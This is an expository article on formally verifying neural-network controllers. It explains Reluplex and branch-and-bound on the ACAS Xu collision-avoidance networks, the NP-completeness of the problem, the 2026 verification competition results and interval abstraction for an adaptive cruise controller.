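# Formal verification of neural-network controllers by constraint solving and abstract interpretation

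## What it means to prove a neural-network controller safe

Formal verification of a neural-network controller means trying to prove mathematically that a neural network controlling a machine or process will not cause a forbidden command or outcome from any state in a given set. If the claim is false, the attempt may produce a specific state from which the system fails. The equations describing the machine come from control theory, and the proof techniques come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Applications include aircraft collision avoidance, cruise control, spacecraft docking and insulin dosing.

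### The control loop

The controller is the neural network, which maps a measured state to a command. The plant is the physical or computational process that the controller acts on. A simple case is a wheeled robot from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify control systems, whose latest results Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. The robot's state consists of its position (p, q), its heading θ and its speed v. The network issues two numbers, u1 for the rate of turn and u2 for the acceleration, and the plant obeys

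dp/dt = v cos θ, dq/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = u1, dv/dt = u2.

If x is the whole state and u is the whole command, the general form is dx/dt = f(x, u), where f determines how fast each part of the state changes.

A digital controller cannot recompute its command at every instant, so it works in a repeating cycle that engineers call sample-and-hold. Sensors sample the state, the network computes a command, and the actuators hold that command for a fixed period (0.2 seconds for the robot) while the plant evolves. *ReachNN* (2019) gives the plant's equation between times iδ and (i+1)δ as dx/dt = f(x, u(iδ)), where δ is the length of the period. The state x changes continuously while the command u(iδ) stays constant.

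The controller and the plant together form the closed loop. "Open loop" means the network examined alone. The network runs 30 times during the robot's six-second task, and each command affects the states from which the network computes all later commands.

### ReLU networks and their training

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function in verified controllers is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Some controllers instead use smooth functions such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent. Neurons form layers, and each layer's outputs are the inputs to the next.

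A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its output is a linear function of its input as long as every ReLU stays on the same side of zero, and changes to a different linear function when one of them switches. The robot's controller has 128 ReLUs in its two hidden layers, which allows up to 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) on-off patterns, although many may never occur. Such controllers are tiny by the standards of current AI, and none in the 2026 ARCH-COMP benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons.

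Engineers often train such a network to imitate a slower controller, usually model predictive control (MPC). At every sample, MPC solves an optimisation problem over the predicted future and applies the first command. This can take too long on the on-board hardware. For a small balancing robot, *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) reports a solving time of several hundred milliseconds on a desktop processor. The imitating network has four layers of 100 neurons and was trained on 3.5 million random states paired with optimal commands. It computes a command on the robot itself in under 300 microseconds. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), exact MPC consistently takes longer than the tool's one-millisecond control cycle, while the network finishes within it.

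The network only approximates its teacher, so a guarantee that held for the teacher may not hold for the network. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats the worst-case gap between the two as something to verify separately.

The other common route is reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error in a simulator that rewards good behaviour. It suits tasks whose requirements do not fit a classical design. Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, trained a network of 75,273 parameters to dock a spacecraft under seventeen operational limits. They compared it with a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller that minimises a quadratic cost. The regulator docked in every simulated episode, but on 33.1%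 of time steps it broke limits that its cost function cannot express. The network broke limits at a third of the regulator's overall rate and docked in 78.7% of episodes on average. That may be a good trade, but these statistics do not show which starting states lead to failed dockings or broken limits.

### Specifications

A specification states precisely which starting states are allowed and what must or must not follow from them. For a network in open loop, it consists of what Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls a precondition and a postcondition. For every input that satisfies the precondition, the output must satisfy the postcondition. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a robot must not choose "right" when there is an obstacle to its right. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition.

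A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and computes

u = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The property to prove is that u ≤ 2.5 everywhere on this square. The true range of u is [0, 2], so the property holds, but the verifier is not given that range. A counterexample would be a point in the square where u exceeds 2.5. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for open-loop verifiers, specifies properties in terms of counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each specification file defines what would count as a counterexample, and the property holds if nothing fits the definition.

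Closed-loop specifications concern trajectories, and most are of three kinds:

- Avoid: no trajectory from the starting set ever enters a forbidden region.
- Remain: every trajectory stays inside a given region for a given time. One ARCH-COMP benchmark requires a cart on a spring to keep all four of its state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds.
- Reach: every trajectory arrives in a target region within a given time.

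The wheeled robot must avoid one region and reach another. It starts at rest with both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1. For six seconds it must stay out of the square where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2, and at the end of that time both coordinates must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

An open-loop proof does not settle whether the closed loop is safe. Even if a network brakes at every state near an obstacle, the robot could still hit it by arriving too fast to stop. Conversely, a bad command at some state does no harm if the system never reaches that state. Choosing the property to prove is also difficult. A proof that the robot never turns right into an obstacle does not rule out driving straight into one. Some in the field, including Albarghouthi, argue that specification is harder than verification.

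### Why simulations do not add up to a proof

A simulation computes one trajectory from one starting state. The robot's starting set is a continuous region with infinitely many positions, so any finite number of runs leaves almost all of them untried. A fine grid still has this problem, and it soon requires too many runs to be practical. With six uncertain state variables, a grid with 100 values for each takes 10^12 runs.

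In the small network, u takes only the values 0, 1 and 2 at the nine points where x1 and x2 are each −1, 0 or 1. These values all satisfy u ≤ 2.5, but they don't prove that the bound holds everywhere, because a function that spikes to 10 between the points could produce the same values. Ruling out such a spike requires knowledge of the formula. Samples can therefore contribute to a proof if they come with a bound on how fast the output can change between points. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples the starting set densely and uses such a bound to cover the points in between. Simulation is also good at finding failures. Falsification deliberately searches simulated runs for a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove the controller safe.

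### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Some definitions of soundness, such as the one in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), also require every reported counterexample to be genuine.

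Many verifiers stay sound by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. If this larger set avoids the forbidden region, so does the system. If the two overlap, the overlap may consist entirely of behaviours that cannot occur, which Urban and Miné (2021) call a false alarm in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. For the small network, an estimate that u lies in [0, 2.4] would prove the property, while the equally sound estimate [0, 3] would leave it undecided.

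A verifier returns one of three verdicts, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) label "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. An ARCH-COMP airplane benchmark is a clear example of a "falsified" verdict. The airplane's sideways position must stay between −1 and 1, but it leaves that range within seven control periods when every uncertain variable starts at its maximum. Three tools found violations. Because simulation introduces numerical error, one of them, CORA, also encloses the simulated run in a computed set and checks that the violation persists.

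An "unknown" result means only that the tool could not settle the question, so the controller may be safe or unsafe. For one version of the wheeled robot's network, CORA proved the specification in 412 seconds, and CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 seconds after splitting the starting set into 640 pieces, but JuliaReach could not prove it. VNN-COMP's scoring favours caution in such cases, since it awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for an unknown, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

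Better engineering can make unknowns rarer, but only up to a point. For a ReLU network in open loop, with input and output regions bounded by linear constraints, the question is NP-complete. Algorithms can always answer it, but every known one takes exponential time in the worst cases. The closed loop is harder still: Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every loop, whether it ever reaches a target region. They built a ReLU network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer. They then joined it to a plant that returns the network's command as the next state, so that running the loop runs the machine's program. Deciding whether this loop reaches a certain state amounts to deciding whether the program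 halts, a problem long known to be undecidable for such machines.

Most tools check safety only over a fixed period of time. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the problem is still undecidable for plants with non-linear equations, so the paper uses a sound over-approximation of the reachable states.

### What a proof about a model leaves out

A closed-loop proof is about a model's equations, so it covers a faulty speed sensor, a worn brake or a gust of wind only if the model includes them. One ARCH-COMP benchmark models a simplified car and adds an unknown disturbance of at most 0.0001 to its acceleration. A proof for this model covers every disturbance up to that size but no larger ones. If the equations are wrong, the proof is still valid for the model but may not apply to the real machine.

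Small modelling choices can reverse a verdict. The single-pendulum benchmark requires a controller to bring a pendulum's angle below 1 radian within half a second and keep it between 0 and 1 until the end of the first second. Under sample-and-hold, with a new command every 0.05 seconds, three tools verified it. A fourth, immrax, can only treat the network as responding continuously, and under that assumption a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set misses the deadline. The network and the pendulum's equation of motion are the same in both cases. (The benchmark also sets friction to zero and gravitational acceleration to 1, so neither answer is about a pendulum on a laboratory bench.)

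Methods that propagate sets of states depend on highly accurate, deterministic models, which Manganaris and colleagues consider a basic limitation. They also note that most demonstrations have been on small simulated systems. In addition, many proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so a proof about the model of a network may not hold for the network as it runs.

### Two families of method

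Both main approaches come from the verification of ordinary programs, which goes back to Turing's 1949 proof that a routine for computing factorials was correct. A feedforward network is in one respect an easy program to analyse, because it contains no loops, but using it as a controller creates a feedback loop between the network and the plant.

Constraint solving descends from the program logic that Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur developed in the late 1960s. Tools in that tradition turn a program and its specification into logical conditions and pass them to an automatic solver. For a neural network, the verifier writes every neuron as an equation, adds the allowed inputs and the negation of the property, and searches for a solution. In the small example, it would look for x1 and x2 in the square with u > 2.5. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the verifier shows that none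 exists, it has proved the property. The search is difficult because each ReLU can be on or off, so the number of cases multiplies quickly. Albarghouthi notes that this family of methods is also called complete verification. Li and colleagues find that such methods typically scale poorly, in part because they make little use of the parallelism of graphics processors.

Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, analyses a program by running it on sets of values instead of single values. Where the exact set would be too complicated to store, the analyser substitutes a simpler, larger one. Aircraft manufacturers already use this approach for conventional software. The analyser Astrée checks avionics programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors, with very few false alarms. For a neural network, the method sends the whole input region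 through the layers in one pass. This is fast and sound, but the enlargements accumulate and the result can be "unknown". The standard remedy is to split the region and analyse the parts separately, since smaller regions need less enlargement. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2026, combines bounds computed this way with systematic splitting, known as branch and bound, and can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

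## Aircraft collision advisories checked by constraint solving

The best-known test case for constraint solving is a set of neural networks that researchers built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks with a new solver. At the time, existing tools could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Verifier competitions still use these networks.

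### The ACAS Xu networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system developed after a series of midair collisions. For its next-generation counterpart, ACAS X, designers compute the best advisories in advance by solving an optimisation problem that weighs the risk of collision against needless alerts. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises only horizontal turns. Its lookup table of advisories takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with neural networks. The resulting 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

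Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

Two more quantities, the previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network to use. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers chose nine values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds. The network computes a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

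Katz and colleagues describe the networks as an early prototype, intended to run onboard aircraft, and report no deployment.

### Three of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. In the three below, y_COC is the score for "clear of conflict".

- Property 1: if the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" gets a good score. If ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then y_COC ≤ 1,500.
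- Property 3: if the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then y_COC is not the lowest score.
- Property 7: if the aircraft will stay vertically separated for a long time, the network never advises a strong turn. If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200, with any θ and ψ, then neither strong turn has the lowest score.

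Property 3 applies to 42 networks but covers a small region of the input space. Property 7 applies to one network (τ = 100 seconds, previous advisory "clear of conflict") and covers every direction and heading out to about ten nautical miles. All ten properties are open-loop, so proving property 3 does not show that the advised turn prevents a collision.

### Writing the question as constraints

The solver gives each ReLU an input variable z and an output variable a. A linear equation sets each z to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and each pair must satisfy a = max(0, z). The solver then adds the input region and the negation of the property. To negate property 3, it requires y_COC to be less than or equal to each of the other four scores. The negation of property 7 is that either strong left or strong right has the lowest score, so the solver must rule out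 both cases.

For the small network from the introduction, with the property u ≤ 2.5, the full set of constraints is

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2,
a1 = max(0, z1), a2 = max(0, z2),
u = a1 + a2, −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, u ≥ 2.5.

(The exact negation is u > 2.5, but linear solvers prefer "at least", and if nothing satisfies u ≥ 2.5 then nothing satisfies u > 2.5 either.)

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can already decide such questions. They combine a search over true-or-false choices with a specialised procedure, in this case for linear arithmetic. The obvious way to use one is to write each ReLU as "if z ≥ 0 then a = z, else a = 0". In the worst case, the solver then has to try every combination of branches, and 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

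### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may lie outside their allowed bounds, and the algorithm repairs them one at a time. The equations express some variables (the "basic" ones) in terms of the rest. The algorithm can change a non-basic variable directly and recompute the basic ones. To change a basic variable, it first swaps that variable with a non-basic one and rewrites the equations, a step called a pivot. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable can move within its own bounds to bring it closer, the constraints have no solution.

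Katz and colleagues also let the ReLU constraints be violated temporarily. Once all variables are within bounds, Reluplex looks for a pair that violates a = max(0, z) and changes either a or z to fit the other, pivoting first if necessary. If this pushes another variable out of bounds, the simplex steps resume. If every bound and every ReLU constraint holds, the current values are a solution.

The following slightly simplified run searches the small network for an input with u ≥ 1.5. Such inputs exist, so the search should succeed.

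| Repair | x1 | x2 | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with all values at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u is too small: raise it to 1.5 by raising a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| a1 and z1 disagree: raise z1 to 1.5 by raising x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| x1 is too large: lower it to 1 and raise x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| a2 and z2 disagree: raise a2 to 0.5, which lowers a1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
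| a1 and z1 disagree: raise a1 to 1.5, which raises u | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The final row satisfies every constraint, and the network does output 2 at the point (1, 0.5). The solver did not have to fix any ReLU as on or off in advance.

Repairs can also repeat in an endless cycle. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits the problem into two cases when a count reaches five. In the active case z ≥ 0 and a = z, and in the inactive case z ≤ 0 and a = 0. The ReLU is linear in each case. If the solver eventually splits every ReLU, only ordinary simplex problems remain, so the search always ends. The method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. The 2017 program used floating-point arithmetic, which is faster but does not guarantee soundness.

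The solver can avoid many splits by deducing tighter bounds. In the small network, z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so neither a1 nor a2 can exceed 2. If u = a1 + a2 is at least 2.5, then a1 must be at least 0.5, so the first ReLU is active. The same argument shows that the second is active too. Then u = z1 + z2 = 2x1, which is at most 2. This contradicts u ≥ 2.5 and proves the property without any splits. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the solver could settle the rest by such deductions.

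### Relaxing and splitting

Another way to handle a ReLU is to replace it with linear inequalities that allow slightly too much. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the triangle relaxation replaces a = max(0, z) with

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

On a graph of a against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and its upper side is the straight line between the ReLU's endpoints. A linear solver can then quickly find the largest output the inequalities allow. This may be higher than the network's true maximum, because the triangle also contains points that are not on the ReLU.

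For the small network, l = −2 and h = 2, so the upper side is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

u ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This is too weak to prove u ≤ 2.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, for example, the relaxation allows both neurons to output 1.5, although they really output 1. Splitting the first neuron helps:

- If the first neuron is inactive, a1 = 0 and u = a2 ≤ 2. This case is finished.
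- If it is active, a1 = x1 + x2. The second neuron is still relaxed, so u ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1. This case needs another split.
  - If the second neuron is inactive, u = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.
  - If the second neuron is active, u = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 ≤ 2.

The three finished cases, called leaves because the splits form a tree, cover the whole square and prove that u ≤ 2. There are four on-off patterns, but the proof needs only three leaves because the first case did not depend on the second neuron. In a larger network, a case that closes early can eliminate an enormous number of patterns. This method is branch and bound applied to neurons, and the fastest current tools also use it, but they usually compute the bounds by propagating them through the layers, which takes less computation than solving a linear program for each case.

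### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program consists of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Companies use such programs for scheduling and logistics, so powerful commercial solvers exist. To encode a ReLU, the verifier adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 and picks a constant M larger than any value that z or a can take in size. The "big-M" constraints, here written with one switch variable where Katz and colleagues use two, are

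a ≥ 0,
z − a ≤ M(1 − δ),
z − a ≥ −M(1 − δ),
a ≤ Mδ,
z ≤ Mδ.

If δ = 1, the second and third lines force a = z, and the last two have no effect. If δ = 0, the last two lines force a = 0 and z ≤ 0, and the second and third have no effect.

The solver first lets δ take fractional values, which makes the problem linear, and then branches on δ = 0 and δ = 1. A larger M loosens the first bound. In the small network, fractional values of δ allow a to be as large as (z + M)/2, so the first bound on the output is u ≤ 1 + M. With M = 2, the smallest value that works, the bound is 3, the same as with the triangle relaxation. With M = 1,000, it is 1,001, which is too loose to be useful.

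Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with the commercial solver Gurobi and four general SMT solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. For each query, a solver had four hours to determine whether a particular score could reach a given value. Gurobi answered three queries in a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Its logs showed that it failed whenever it had to split cases. The very large M used in the encoding may have contributed. Of the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat answered two queries each, and CVC4 and Z3 answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds each.

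Mixed-integer programming remains useful for small networks. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses it for these networks after computing tight bounds on every neuron with faster methods.

### Learning from failed cases

A solver that splits many neurons can waste time by reaching the same contradiction repeatedly. Suppose it assumes that neuron 5 is active and neuron 17 is inactive, then splits six more neurons before it finds a contradiction. If the contradiction follows from the first two assumptions alone, the solver can undo all six later splits at once. Reluplex backtracks in this way.

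Solvers for pure true-or-false problems also record the reason for the failure as a new constraint, called a clause. In this case the clause is "neuron 5 is inactive or neuron 17 is active". It holds everywhere in the search, so the solver never has to explore the combination of neuron 5 active and neuron 17 inactive again. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning.

NeuralSAT, a verifier by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, searches over the on-off states of neurons. After its search engine chooses states, a second component uses over-approximation to check whether any input could produce them and violate the property. If none could, the engine learns from the conflict and backtracks. NeuralSAT therefore combines a search method from constraint solving with a feasibility check that resembles abstract interpretation. *The 6th International Verification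 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the competition in which it came second of seven tools. It came fourth of thirteen in 2026. Its developers, unlike those of many other tools, do not tune its parameters for each benchmark.

Katz and a larger group published Marabou, the direct successor of Reluplex, in 2019. It accepts more kinds of networks and activation functions than Reluplex and can divide a query among several processors. It was not ranked in the 2025 or 2026 competition, although its developers contributed a benchmark. Researchers still build on the Reluplex algorithm itself, for example in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks.

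### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for finding them, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would yield fast algorithms for all the others. For a ReLU network, the on-off pattern of a counterexample is enough for an easy check, because fixing the pattern leaves only linear constraints.

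To show that the problem is as hard as any in the class, one can turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "p or q or not r" fails only if p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, and

ReLU(r − p − q)

equals 1 in that case and 0 in all the others. With one such neuron per clause, the output

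y1 = 1 − (sum of the clause neurons)

reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle, so the network needs a way to exclude them. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Let y2 be the sum of these expressions over all the inputs. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 then exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula. (The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this last step does not work, because it accepts x = 0.5, but the theorem is correct.)

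The sat_relu benchmark in the 2026 competition is built this way. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. He knew the right answers in advance, so the benchmark also tests whether the verifiers are correct. Four tools, including NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 within a limit of about 100 seconds each. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a counterexample for every satisfiable formula but could not prove any of the rest unsatisfiable, which requires ruling out up to 2^100 assignments rather than finding one that works.

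This worst case does not mean that any particular network is hard to verify, and trained controllers are not built to encode logic problems. In practice, running times vary widely even between networks of the same size.

### The 2017 results

Reluplex settled most of the ten properties, but slowly. The times below are totals for the queries that it finished.

| Property | Networks | Outcome in 2017 | Total time |
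|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2 | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3 | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8 | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9 | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The finished queries took about ten days of computing in total. Property 1 alone required 1.5 million case splits, far fewer than the 2^300 cases that 300 ReLUs could produce. For each property, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69 of the 300 ReLUs.

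The counterexamples had different causes. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even if the intruder is far away, and the specification needed to change to allow this. Property 8 requires the network to repeat "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict" if the previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation is large. Its counterexample exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

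Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, or whether small changes to the input can change the advisory. At one of the five points they tried, no change of up to 0.025 in the network's inputs changed the advisory, but some change of up to 0.05 did. They also tried to prove a more general property, that any two nearby inputs anywhere in the input space get similar scores. This requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they could prove it only for small networks.

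### The position in 2026

The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties. Properties 1 to 4 were checked on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, making 186 instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report the following results, where "penalised" answers are incorrect ones or counterexamples that failed validation.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample | Penalised | Undecided |
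|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 | 3 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 | 2 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 0 | 7 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 3 | 5 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 | 9 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 | 29 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 0 | 68 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 94 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 | 55 |

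Three tools solved every problem. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created one of them, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. SobolBox estimates the range of the outputs by sampling and optimisation, so its 115 "proved" answers are not strict proofs. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, although none of them was wrong here.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property by bounding the outputs without splitting, and stops if neither works. It solved 92 of the 186 instances, so about half of this benchmark no longer requires a sophisticated verifier.

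Verification times have fallen from hours to seconds. Going by the order in which the results appear, PyRAT proved property 1 for every network in between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. Vibecheck proved property 6 in 8.4 seconds, compared with 50 hours in 2017. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, showing that the network can advise a strong turn even when the aircraft will remain vertically separated for 100 seconds. Better hardware explains part of the improvement, since most of the 2026 tools ran on graphics processors, but the leading tools have also replaced simplex with bound propagation.

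Some of the 47 counterexamples are weak evidence of a safety problem. Katz and colleagues did not apply properties 3 and 4 to the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away. In such situations "clear of conflict" may be a reasonable answer even to an intruder straight ahead. The competition includes these networks, and all six resulting instances have counterexamples. On the 36 networks that Reluplex checked for property 2, the 2026 tools proved the property for two and refuted it for 34, whereas Reluplex had proved it for one and refuted it for 35. Rounding errors in Reluplex could explain the difference, as could small differences in how the two specifications state the input bounds.

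With the original properties largely solved, the competition has added harder questions about the same networks. Two new benchmarks, with 50 instances each, test monotonicity and equivalence. Monotonicity means that increasing a certain input never moves a certain output in the wrong direction, so a verifier has to compare two runs of the same network. Equivalence means that two networks give the same or nearly the same outputs throughout a region, which an engineer might want to prove after compressing or retraining a controller. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, could not express such questions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) provides a more expressive language that defines precisely what each query means and allows a query to refer to several networks.

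On the equivalence benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, proving 46 and finding counterexamples to 4. PyRAT solved 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. These queries have the same two-network structure that limited Katz and colleagues to small networks in 2017. On the monotonicity benchmark, all 50 properties were false, and four tools found every counterexample. It is unclear whether this reveals a defect in the networks, because the competition report does not describe which inputs and outputs the queries compare. A lookup table for collision avoidance also need not be monotonic, because the best turn changes from right to left as an intruder's direction shifts from left to right.

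## A cruise controller checked by abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs a network on sets of values instead of single ones. This suits closed loops because a verifier that follows the plant through time needs, at every control cycle, a set containing every command the network could issue. One of the simpler examples is the adaptive cruise control benchmark in ARCH-COMP, in which a car must keep a safe distance from a braking car ahead. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that the car keeps a safe distance.

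### The two cars

The car under automatic control, called the ego car, follows a lead car. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration γ. Sasaki and colleagues give both cars the same equations:

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = γ, dγ/dt = −2γ + 2c − 0.0001v².

Here c is the commanded acceleration and the last term is air drag. The actual acceleration lags behind the command and makes up about 63% of the difference in half a second. The starting intervals are as follows.

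| | Lead car | Ego car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

At time zero the lead car starts to brake, with c = −2 from then on. Every 0.1 seconds the network computes a command for the ego car from five inputs: the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 s), the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and the difference between their speeds. It has five layers of 20 neurons. For five seconds, or 50 control cycles, the cars must satisfy

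x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_ego.

At 30 m/s the required distance is 52 metres, so a violation would not necessarily mean a collision.

This specification leaves the controller a wide margin. The cars start at least 79 metres apart, and if the ego car held its speed, it would still have about 15 metres to spare after five seconds. In the worst case, a constant acceleration command of about 0.9 m/s² would break the requirement. The proof therefore has to show that the network does not keep accelerating towards a braking car, which is easier than showing that it brakes well.

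### Intervals

The simplest abstraction replaces each input and neuron value in the network with an interval. For each weighted sum, the verifier finds the minimum by taking an input's lower end where its weight is positive and its upper end where its weight is negative. The opposite choices give the maximum. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, h] into [max(0, l), max(0, h)], which becomes an input to the next layer. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

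The small network from the earlier sections computes u = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. Both sums, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLU outputs, a1 and a2, lie in [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic therefore gives [0, 4] for u, although the true range is [0, 2]. This bound is too wide because it ignores the neurons' shared dependence on x2. For u to equal 4, a1 and a2 would both have to be 2, but a1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and a2 only when x2 = −1.

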